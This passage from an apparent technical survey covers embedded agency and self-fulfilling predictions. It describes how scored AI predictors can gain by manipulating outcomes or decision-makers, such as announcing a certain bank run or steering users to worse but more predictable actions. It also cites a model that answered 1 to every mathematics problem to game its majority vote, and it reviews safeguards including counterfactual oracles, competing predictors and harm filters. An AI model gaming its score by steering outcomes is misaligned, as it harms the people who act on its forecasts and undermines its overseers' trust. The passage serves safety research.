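Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so its actions give it no evidence about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes these beliefs joint. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent holds a mixture ρ of these universes and updates it on both actions and observations. When the agent considers an action, it predicts the consequences by conditioning ρ on that action, so the action counts as evidence about which universe it is in.

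This matters when the environment contains similar agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Let each receive 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the cooperator 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the twin does, so an agent that treats its choice as independent of the twin's will defect. Suppose instead that the agent believes the twin will make the same choice as it does with probability q. It then expects 0.6q if it cooperates and 0.2q + (1 − q) if it defects, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q exceeds 5/7, about 71 per cent. A preference for simple hypotheses makes such beliefs more likely, because a universe whose agents share code has a shorter description than one whose agents don't.

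Conditioning ρ on an action requires ρ to give that action positive probability, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. They also require a grain of truth, which means that ρ gives weight to the actual universe, including the agent. Then ρ's forecasts of the agent and of everything else converge to the true probabilities. They extend reflective oracles to the embedded case to show that both conditions can hold for a class that includes every computable universe. They also construct an alternative to these oracles, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself.

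The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given the real similarities between the agents. Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to within any ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

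The difference matters because the convergence theorem covers only what happens, not what would have happened. An agent that has always defected will accurately forecast what follows defection, but it may be badly wrong about what would follow cooperation, and a subjective equilibrium can depend on that belief.

### The five-and-ten problem

The simplest version of this failure involves no other agents. A five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill lie on a table, and the agent may take one. Suppose the agent is certain it will take the five. To evaluate the ten, it has to condition on an event with probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero, so the estimate can be anything. If that estimate happens to be lower than its estimate for the five, the agent takes the five. Its certainty was justified, its estimate for the five is exactly right, and no observation will contradict its estimate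 for the ten, because it never takes the ten.

The belief is a fixed point, but it stops being one if the agent has even a tiny chance of taking the ten by accident. The conditional estimate is then well defined, and an accurate world model gives the correct value of ten dollars. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, used this fact to design an oracle that rules out the bad belief.

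Taylor's conditional oracle compares conditional probabilities, such as the chances of a good outcome if the agent takes the ten and if it takes the five. The fixed point is now a probability distribution over possible oracles. A distribution is fully mixed if every possible oracle has a positive probability, so that the agent takes each action at least occasionally. All the conditional probabilities are then defined. Taylor accepts any other distribution as self-consistent only if it is, roughly, a limit of fully mixed distributions whose correct answers approach that same limit. A version of Kakutani's theorem again shows that such a distribution exists. In the five-and-ten problem, the correct answer for every fully mixed distribution is to take the ten, so in the limit the agent takes the ten with probability 1. Game theorists use a similar device, trembling-hand perfection, to exclude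 equilibria that hold only because no player ever makes a mistake.

The device can fail if the agent decides in two stages. Suppose the first stage chooses between ending with a utility of 0 and passing control to the second, which chooses between 0.5 and 1. The small errors in the two stages can be correlated. For example, the second stage might choose 1 only once in a hundred times in the nearby distributions, with the first stage ending with 0 on 80 per cent of those occasions. The expected utility is then 0.2 conditional on the second stage choosing 1 and nearly 0.5 conditional on it choosing 0.5, so it chooses 0.5. This can remain true as the errors shrink to zero. In the limit, the agent always passes control and always chooses 0.5, because of correlated errors that it no longer makes.

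A cooperative oracle, a more ambitious idea, would have to settle on an equilibrium that is good for the players jointly, whereas a reflective oracle may settle on one that leaves every player worse off, as in the project example. An existence proof covers a version of the idea that treats each player's strategy as a point in space. Extending it to actual oracles is difficult because Kakutani's theorem requires each player's acceptable responses to form a convex set, and the responses that real oracles can produce may not form one.

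In a two-player counterexample, player A tosses a fair coin, so the oracle may randomise freely when queried about A at threshold 0.5. Player B makes this query and plays move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query and plays move 1 if the second answer is also 1, or move 2 if it is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, B plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities r², r(1 − r) and 1 − r.

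| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| r = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Halfway between these two | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| r = 0.79, the only match for move 1 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

No value of r produces the third row, so the set of B's possible responses lacks a point that convexity requires. The original existence proof avoids this problem because it only needs the set of possible answers to each individual query to be convex, and that set includes every probability from 0 to 1. A strategy that combines several answers multiplies their probabilities, and the products trace out a curve, which is not convex.

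The translation to real oracles succeeds if every player's strategy varies continuously with what the others do. But an agent that takes the better action violates this condition. In matching pennies, it switches from always playing heads to always playing tails when its opponent's probability of heads crosses one half.

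## What a scored predictor gains by steering, and training that removes the gain

The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour one fixed point over another. But developers train actual predictors to score well, and a predictor whose forecasts affect events can do so either by forecasting more accurately or by making events easier to forecast.

### Why a proper rule stops rewarding honesty

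A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of forecast and outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, a forecaster who gave probability p to the outcome that occurred scores log p. A proper rule gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956.

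For a yes-or-no event, let H(v) be the expected score of a report v when v is also the true probability. If the true probability is q instead, every smooth proper rule gives an expected score of the form

S(v, q) = H(v) + H′(v)(q − v),

where H is a convex curve. The right-hand side is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at v. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so the best report is v = q, whose line meets the curve exactly at q.

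Under the usual rules H is lowest at one half and highest at 0 and 1, because near-certain events are easier to forecast. This gives a forecaster no reason to lie about an event they can't influence. But if the true probability is g(v), raising the report slightly changes the expected score at the rate

H″(v)(g(v) − v) + H′(v)g′(v).

The term with g(v) − v pulls the report towards the truth. The other term rewards moving the truth to where forecasting is easier. At a fixed point the pull towards the truth is zero, so unless H′(v)g′(v) happens to be zero as well, some nearby inaccurate report scores better. The best report, if it isn't 0 or 1, satisfies

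v − g(v) = g′(v)H′(v)/H″(v).

Under squared loss, H′(v)/H″(v) is v − ½, so the best report is wrong by the slope of g times its distance from one half. For the biased coin in the section on retraining, the slope was 0.2 and the optimal forecast of 0.83 was about 0.07 too high. The same effect is why the self-consistent estimate had the highest risk in the project example.

The bank run shows how far this can go. None of its three self-consistent forecasts has the lowest expected loss.

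| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

An AI that minimised expected squared loss would announce that a run on the bank was certain. This forecast would be only about five percentage points too high, and the bank would very probably fail.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases are normal. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report is optimal when the report has no influence) and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is that probability and whose slope stays below 1 in absolute value, yet some other report scores better than the fixed point. They also prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out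 distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and a fixed point.

### How wrong the best report can be

If the slope of g is at most L in absolute value, the formula above limits the error under squared loss to L/2. For example, if L = 0.2, the forecast is off by at most ten percentage points. When L is below 1, the best report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the single fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar bounds for other smooth rules and for any number of outcomes.

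A better scoring rule can shrink the error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studied an earlier model of yes-or-no forecasts that also included audits. It showed that proper rules can reward manipulation and constructed a simple class of rules that does not. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes and a known limit L, a designer can make the error as small as they like while keeping the rule proper. The designer does this by choosing a curve H whose second derivative is large compared with its slope. If H(v) = e^{Kv}, then H′/H″ = 1/K, and the error is at most L/K. With L = 0.6 and K = 60, it is at most one percentage point.

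The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 60, a given misreport lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A human expert paid by this rule would have millions of dollars at stake in the first case and small change in the second, and an AI trained with it might learn very little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

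Such a rule still favours some fixed points over others. Because e^{Kv} rises with v, the highest self-consistent forecast gets the best score, so a nearly honest AI would put the probability of a bank run at about 0.9. With e^{−Kv}, it would put it at about 0.1. The designer has to know beforehand which direction is safe.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. For small L, the lowest error bound that a proper rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than in proportion to L.

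Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with linear reaction functions and the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to squared loss. With two outcomes, the largest errors matched the theoretical bound for slopes up to 0.5. Above that they fell, because the reaction function then follows the report closely and the report can't go below 0 or above 1. For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reaction functions and stopped the 52 runs that took more than two minutes, which left 948 results. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. It averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. The bounds based on L alone were loose here, and the position of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did.

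These figures are for a forecaster who knows the reaction function and exploits it perfectly. Whether a trained predictor would resemble that forecaster depends on how its developers trained it.

### Predictors that make the world easier to predict

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about people who build a general prediction machine and argue over whether it will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. One fear is that a machine designed to minimise error will choose prophecies that also make the world more predictable. This assumes that either the training process or the machine itself compares forecasts by the error that follows from making them. Another fear requires a weaker assumption, that parts of the machine gain influence whenever their forecasts succeed. Those parts would resemble traders in a prediction market, and a trader can profit by making a bet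 come true. Oesterheld and colleagues' market model is somewhat reassuring, because its equilibrium forecasts are close to fixed points when every trader is small, but a trader with a large share of the market is still dangerous.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Predicting perverse donors* that a tiny gap between ordinary forecasts and outcomes can move the self-confirming forecast very far away. For example, a charity might normally receive £100,000 and have donors who always give £1 more than the published forecast until the total reaches £10 million. Any ordinary forecast would be off by only £1, but the only exactly correct forecast would be £10 million. If the donors always gave £1 less, the only exactly correct forecast would be zero.

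A predictor retrained on the previous year's total would take 9.9 million rounds to reach £10 million, but one that searched for a self-consistent forecast could get there immediately. Armstrong therefore says the danger depends on how self-confirming exotic forecasts are compared with mundane ones, and on how well the AI can explore the exotic ones. A predictor that only extrapolates from past sequences has no examples of exotic forecasts to learn from, although it might learn to reach them gradually.

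Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, want to use language models as predictors of the world, and assume that the models don't plan in this way. They call such models myopic, meaning that each output is the best available prediction and is not chosen to make later predictions easier. A myopic model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would. But myopia in this sense is not enough in the bank example, because even a single forecast of a run affects whether the run happens. An AI that cared only about its score on that forecast could still gain by announcing 1. In the worst case, which Hudson (2024) mentions in *Joint Scoring Rules*, a predictor could gain from people's deaths, because dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

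### What brings out a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two very simple environments to test when learning algorithms exploit their influence over their own data. They call an incentive hidden if pursuing it would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it didn't exist.

In one environment, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the intended predictions are 0 and 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other is not random in the next round. The learner can therefore make its later task easier by giving up some accuracy now. The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. The designers set the discount factor to 0,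 so the agent should consider only the current reward and defect.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. They left the loss and rewards unchanged, but with large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance to improve their future data. More frequent replacement made this more common.

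Part of the explanation is that selection depends on results over a longer period than a single learning step does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced selection with a different outer learning algorithm, the agents cooperated only if that algorithm added up rewards over more than one round. But population-based training led to cooperation even when it selected after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploits a correlation between rounds, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which makes its current reward higher. Q-learning with no outer loop can exploit the same correlation. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, despite a discount factor of 0.

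Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that improves the next round's data then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage in selection. Context swapping brought both tests close to the ordinary results, although populations of ten with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The copies must also not influence one another, which would be hard to arrange for a predictor that the whole public reads.

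It did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a small neural network recommended news articles to several types of user. Seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so tests on weaker systems may not reveal it. The experiment shows that a new selection method can increase drift without any change to the stated objective, but it can't show how strong the drift is on real platforms, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the simulation.

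The language model that came to answer 1 to every mathematics problem is a more recent example of training that raised a score by making the target easier. However, the model changed its own majority vote rather than the world.

### Blocking the signal through the forecast

The most direct remedy is to ignore the forecast's influence on the outcome when adjusting the predictor, by treating each recorded outcome as fixed, as in repeated risk minimization. This deletes H′(v)g′(v) from the formula for the change in expected score and leaves only the pull towards the truth. A learner that takes small steps will then settle only where g(v) = v. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that contingent facts such as the starting point, rather than the score, now determine which fixed point it reaches. For the bank, the method removes the reward for causing a run, but an accurate forecast can still cause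 one.

It also controls only one route by which steering can arise. Hudson lists four others:

- The model may itself search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets may select among models by results, as population-based training does.
- A model trained only on historical data may have learned to seek good scores, and may go on doing so once it can influence events.
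- Future developers may build powerful predictors without gradient methods.

Developers also can't rely on keeping the predictor out of its own world model. If that model includes an AI whose forecasts usually come true, the predictor may forecast whatever that AI would forecast, even if it doesn't represent the AI as itself. This would create another self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

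In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which breaks the link between answer and outcome in the training data. After the oracle answers, a random device either erases the answer before anyone sees it or releases it. If the answer is erased, the developers wait for the outcome and score the answer against it. If it is released, people read and use it, and the oracle receives no score. The oracle therefore can't raise its score with a self-fulfilling prophecy, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. Since it can't tell in advance whether an answer will be erased, its best policy is always to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

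Training only on erased answers takes a lot of data. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions, and people get no help with the 1,000 whose answers are erased. Another problem arises if several companies each run a counterfactual oracle on the same question and erase answers independently. When one company erases its answer, the public still reads the others, so each oracle learns from outcomes that similar oracles have influenced. To prevent this, the companies would have to share a random device and erase their answers together.

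In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest a version without erasure. Their proposed predictor, Scientist AI, could make forecasts for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. As a second safeguard, another copy of the system would check whether a forecast would influence the world in unacceptable ways, such as by affecting an election, and withhold it if so.

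Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that counterfactual answers describe a situation the reader is not in. They are based on the assumption "I never learn this answer", which the reader knows is false and knew would be false when asking. This matters when the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe. Suppose the project team would succeed 30 per cent of the time without a report. A counterfactual oracle gives 0.3, the team reads this and works a little harder, and the probability rises to 0.38.

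How much this matters depends on the decision. Officials deciding whether to issue a flood warning need to know how many people would die without one. An oracle's prediction of 300 deaths is useful to them even if the warning then reduces the number to five. But to plan how many shelter beds to provide, they need to know what will happen after the warning. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money also needs a forecast that accounts for its own effects, because other depositors have read it and may withdraw their money in response. An agent that acts on its own value estimates nearly always needs this kind of forecast, since it can't evaluate a plan well if it assumes that it will ignore the evaluation.

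### Making predictors compete

Forecasts often affect events only because someone responds to them. One could therefore ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the chance of success if the team hires two people and the chance if it hires none. Within each forecast the response is fixed, so the forecast can't change the predicted outcome by changing the response. However, the predictor can now influence which response people choose.

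Hudson illustrates this with an example by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an honest predictor leads the decision-maker to choose A and expects a score of log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the predictor claims that A has only a 0.2 chance but reports B honestly, the decision-maker chooses B, and the predictor expects 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75, or about −0.56. The predictor scores better by steering the decision-maker to the worse but more predictable action, and nobody discovers the lie because A is never tried. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can both prevent this and let the decision-maker always take the best action.

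Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action that looks best. Suppose one predictor forecasts 0.2 for A while the other reports its true estimate of 0.5. The decision-maker still chooses A, and the first predictor's expected score is about 0.22 below the other's. If both forecast 0.2, the decision-maker chooses B and both get 0, but either could gain about 0.22 by reporting 0.5 for A. Steering towards an outcome that is easier to predict gains nothing, because it raises both raw scores equally.

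Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all the predictors honestly forecast its outcome. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasts for actions not taken can still be somewhat wrong unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among the acceptable actions.

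In Hudson's experiments, neural networks forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated user chose among the actions. Hudson deliberately let the training signal run through the user's choice. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's results kept rising. Hudson also further trained networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced the steering faster and further than blocking the signal through the user's choice did. These are small artificial problems, and Hudson names tests on real data as a next step.

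The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information and that the list of actions is detailed enough. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without specifying the dishes. A predictor could still affect the meal by forecasting that the professor won't enjoy it, which encourages a cheap order. Listing more specific actions helps, and a search that repeatedly halves the set of options can handle a very long list.

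An agent that estimates a separate value for each action, as in Q-learning, already uses conditional forecasts of a sort, but they specify only the next action. Its later actions still depend on its later estimates, so for a two-year project the estimates keep most of their influence on the outcome.

### Training in which consequences play no part

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, extend the idea of blocking the signal to the whole training process. Their version of Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which combines a broad prior with the data by the rules of probability. They call the training consequence-invariant, and its main requirements are as follows:

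- The training objective reaches its minimum only at the posterior.
- Neither the objective, the updates nor the choice among saved versions may reward a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers.
- The predictor must learn to treat a published answer as an intervention and to forecast its effects, but no training signal may pass back through the published answer.
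- The dataset must separate facts from claims. It records most text as "this source said X", so that the predictor explains what people say instead of imitating their goals.

Checkpoint selection is on the list because keeping whichever version had the best record after release would repeat what population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' tests. The rules apply only within one training run. Developers may add the observed effects of published answers to the dataset for the next run, so the retraining loop can still operate from one version to the next. However, the new version would have information about which answers were public when the outcomes occurred.

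Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. If a rearrangement of possible futures leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart in the same way. They illustrate the corresponding property of a predictor, invariance, with a point that starts at 0 on a number line. At each step, the point moves right with the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between ¼ and ¾, so any announcement in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could steer the point towards +5 by announcing ¾ when the point is left of +5 and ¼ when it is right of +5, and every forecast would be accurate. But swapping left and right doesn't change the prior, so an invariant predictor that announces ¾ at position 2 must announce ¼ at position −2. It therefore can't steer towards +5 from every position. It could still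 steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves that pattern unchanged.

The requirement applies to the training process, and an imperfectly trained predictor can violate the symmetry by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the chance of getting a dangerous one. They assume a filter that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind this filter still raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with publishing nothing. Now sort all predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

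P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

At most a fraction CR of each band is dangerous, so the same limit holds for all the bands together. This limit is useful only if C and R really are small. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in a million.

For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's filter would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 per cent probability and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. The figure is probably far too low for a neural network, whose errors tend to have common causes. A network that had learned to classify flattery as harmless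 might make thousands of these errors for that reason alone.

For C, Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not directly favour dangerous predictors, because it receives no signal about consequences. It could still favour them by accident if the features that lower the loss also make a predictor dangerous. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it. Searching the low-loss bands, which matter most, would itself be difficult because random weights almost never produce an accurate predictor.

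The safety argument also assumes that the filter would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly, even for the combined effect of many individually acceptable answers. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's forecasts, so it doesn't count a danger that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into facts and claims must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it. They concede that outside tests of a predictor's behaviour could hardly certify that its training was invariant.

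Even if all this worked, there might be several answers, each of which would come true if it were the one published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to audited rules outside the predictor, while Heitzig would avoid the choice by publishing a set of probabilities.

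## Which self-consistent estimates are safe to use

Both proposals are meant to stop a predictor from picking the answer it prefers. But a self-consistent estimate can be unsafe in other ways, which these proposals may not prevent.

### Four meanings of "safe"

An estimate v might count as safe if it is accurate, meaning that g(v) = v. It might also have to survive small disturbances. Under retraining, it does so if the slope of g at the fixed point is between −1 and 1 or, for a table of estimates, if every eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes has absolute value less than 1. People who care mainly about results will want the outcome to be good by the present goal, while those who distrust the predictor will want it to have had no influence on which fixed point it reports.

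None of these properties follows from the other three, because each estimate below lacks exactly one of them.

| Estimate | Accurate | Survives small disturbances | Good outcome | Predictor had no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 where g(v) = v², after retraining from a low start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 where g(v) = v², chosen by the developers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 10 per cent chance of a bank run, which the predictor picked over 90 per cent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
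| A counterfactual oracle's 0.3 for the project team | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When g(v) = v², the slope is 2v, which is 0 at the bad estimate and 2 at the good one. If developers start at 0.99, the first three refits give 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92. After nine refits, the estimate is below 0.01 and the team gives up. The counterfactual oracle's estimate of 0.3 is stable because its answer can't affect the outcomes it trains on. But reading that estimate raises the team's chances from 30 to 38 per cent, which makes the estimate too low.

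Medicine provides a more realistic case of an accurate but harmful estimate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

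Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while treatment raises survival from 20 to 40 per cent for those with fast-growing tumours. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 60 and 40 per cent. If the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50 per cent, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20 per cent. Yet the model becomes better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors. With groups of equal size, the usual measure of this ability rises from 0.60 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If the developers then refit the model, it will correctly predict 60 and 20 per cent. Small errors in these predictions won't change anybody's treatment, so the slope of the reaction function is 0 and the harmful estimate is as stable as an estimate can be.

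A model can become less accurate because its use improved outcomes. For example, if doctors give an effective drug to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack, and who previously received nothing, the model may then rank patients less well because some of the heart attacks it predicted never happened. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has changed no outcomes. Similarly, Perdomo's forecast that was always one point off was almost perfectly calibrated but had nearly the worst possible loss.

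### A consistency condition outside the predictor

Bengio and colleagues require a published answer q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(deployed answer = q)).

Q is the predictor's probability for statement y in context x. The "do" expression marks the published answer as an intervention, which can cause later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. The right-hand side is the predictor's estimate of the reaction function g at q. If that estimate is wrong, an answer can satisfy the condition and still not come true.

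They apply this condition in the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor that selects which answer to publish. Once the prior, the dataset and the published answer are fixed, the predictor has only one correct probability to learn. In the bank example, each forecast the newspaper might print leads to one chance of a run, which the predictor can learn without solving for a fixed point. Several solutions appear only when someone has to decide what to print. If the training target itself had to be self-consistent, it could also have several solutions, and the network might settle on one for reasons nobody could inspect.

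When no answer satisfies the condition, the scaffold can publish one that roughly minimises the gap between the two sides, or publish nothing. Minimising the gap is a neutral rule, but it can have bad results. One example is the team that succeeds with probability 0.8 if the report is below 0.5 and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The gap is smallest, at 0.3, when the report is exactly 0.5, and the team then succeeds with probability 0.2. A report of 0.499 has a slightly larger gap of 0.301, but the team succeeds with probability 0.8.

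When several answers satisfy the condition, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would accept the training loss, calibration on the fixed dataset, the size of the gap, results on fixed tests, and the predictor's own estimates of harm. But the gap is zero for every exact solution, and the loss, calibration and test results describe the predictor, which is the same whichever answer the scaffold publishes. The first four criteria therefore can't distinguish the bank's 0.1 from its 0.9, so in practice the choice will rest on predicted harm.

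### Choosing the answer with less predicted harm

To use this criterion, the designers name a harmful event H. The guardrail, which is the filter from the last section, withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold amount compared with publishing nothing. The scaffold may then prefer the remaining answer with the lowest predicted harm. Suppose H is a run on the bank, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 0.9 would raise the log-odds by about 3.6, printing 0.6 would raise them by 1.8, and printing 0.1 would lower them by 0.8. With a threshold of 1, the newspaper can print only the forecast of 0.1.

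This criterion gives the whole system the goal of avoiding H, and the forecasts become a means to that goal. Bengio and colleagues accept this, describing the guardrail as deliberately sensitive to consequences and the choice of H as a moral decision for people to make. They add that specifying H well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They defend the design by arguing that H affects only the scaffold, where people can read and change it, and that training never rewards the predictor for avoiding H.

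People can dispute a stated goal, but it may still be too narrow. If the bank is already insolvent and H covers only a run this month, a reassuring forecast may let the bank take deposits for another year and lose those as well. The predictor also supplies the harm estimates, so an error in them can lead the scaffold to choose the wrong answer. And the comparison relies on the assumption that publishing nothing is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis when silence is risky.

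The criterion also has more influence when there are more answers to choose from. In the number-line example of the last section, the predictor can announce any probability from ¼ to ¾ that the point will move right, and the announcement will be accurate. Let the harmful event H be the point reaching −5. A scaffold that always prefers less predicted harm will announce ¾ at every step, and the point will drift right by half a unit per step on average. After a hundred steps it will be about 50 units to the right of where it started. The scaffold's tie-breaking choices together control where the point goes, even though each looks harmless, every forecast is accurate, and the predictor never steers.

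### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that an oracle influences events, because people consult it in order to act on its answer. But he wants to remove the choice altogether, because a capable system might learn to use any choice it makes to steer towards outcomes it prefers. His oracle therefore publishes a set C of probabilities.

Let f(C) be the probability of the event after people have read C. A single number p is the special case C = {p}, so f({p}) = g(p). The empty set ∅ stands for declining to answer, so the baseline a = f(∅) is the probability of the event when no answer is given.

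Requiring only that f(C) lie in C is too weak. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but gives the reader no information. If forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both come true, {0.1} and {0.9} also meet it, and no smaller set does, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The requirement also doesn't account for how readers use a set. Someone who reads "between 0.1 and 0.4" may plan for 0.1 alone, which could produce an outcome outside the range.

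Heitzig therefore requires that

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The answer is a set of probabilities, C. Whichever part of C a reader acts on, the resulting probability must lie in C, and every value in C must result from acting on some part of it. To find such sets, he extends the reaction function from numbers to sets by defining F(C) as the set of reactions to all the parts of C. A set meets both conditions exactly when F(C) = C.

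F preserves order for any f. If C is contained in D, every part of C is also a part of D, so F(C) is contained in F(D). Sets of probabilities, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice, which means that every family of them has a greatest lower bound (its intersection) and a least upper bound (its union). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself has a least fixed point and a greatest one, so F has both.

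To prove that F has a least fixed point, consider all the sets C for which F(C) ⊆ C. The set of all probabilities is one of them. Let M be their intersection. For each such C, M ⊆ C, so F(M) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since F(M) lies inside every such C, F(M) ⊆ M. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is one of the sets C, and therefore M ⊆ F(M). Hence F(M) = M. Every other fixed point is also one of the sets C, so it contains M.

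The oracle publishes this least fixed point. The rule gives one particular answer even if f is discontinuous, whereas Brouwer's theorem applies to continuous functions and guarantees only that some fixed point exists. The published set is never empty, because the empty set is a subset of every set and so every fixed point contains the baseline. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains a single number. The set covers the whole range from 0 to 1 only if no smaller set is self-consistent.

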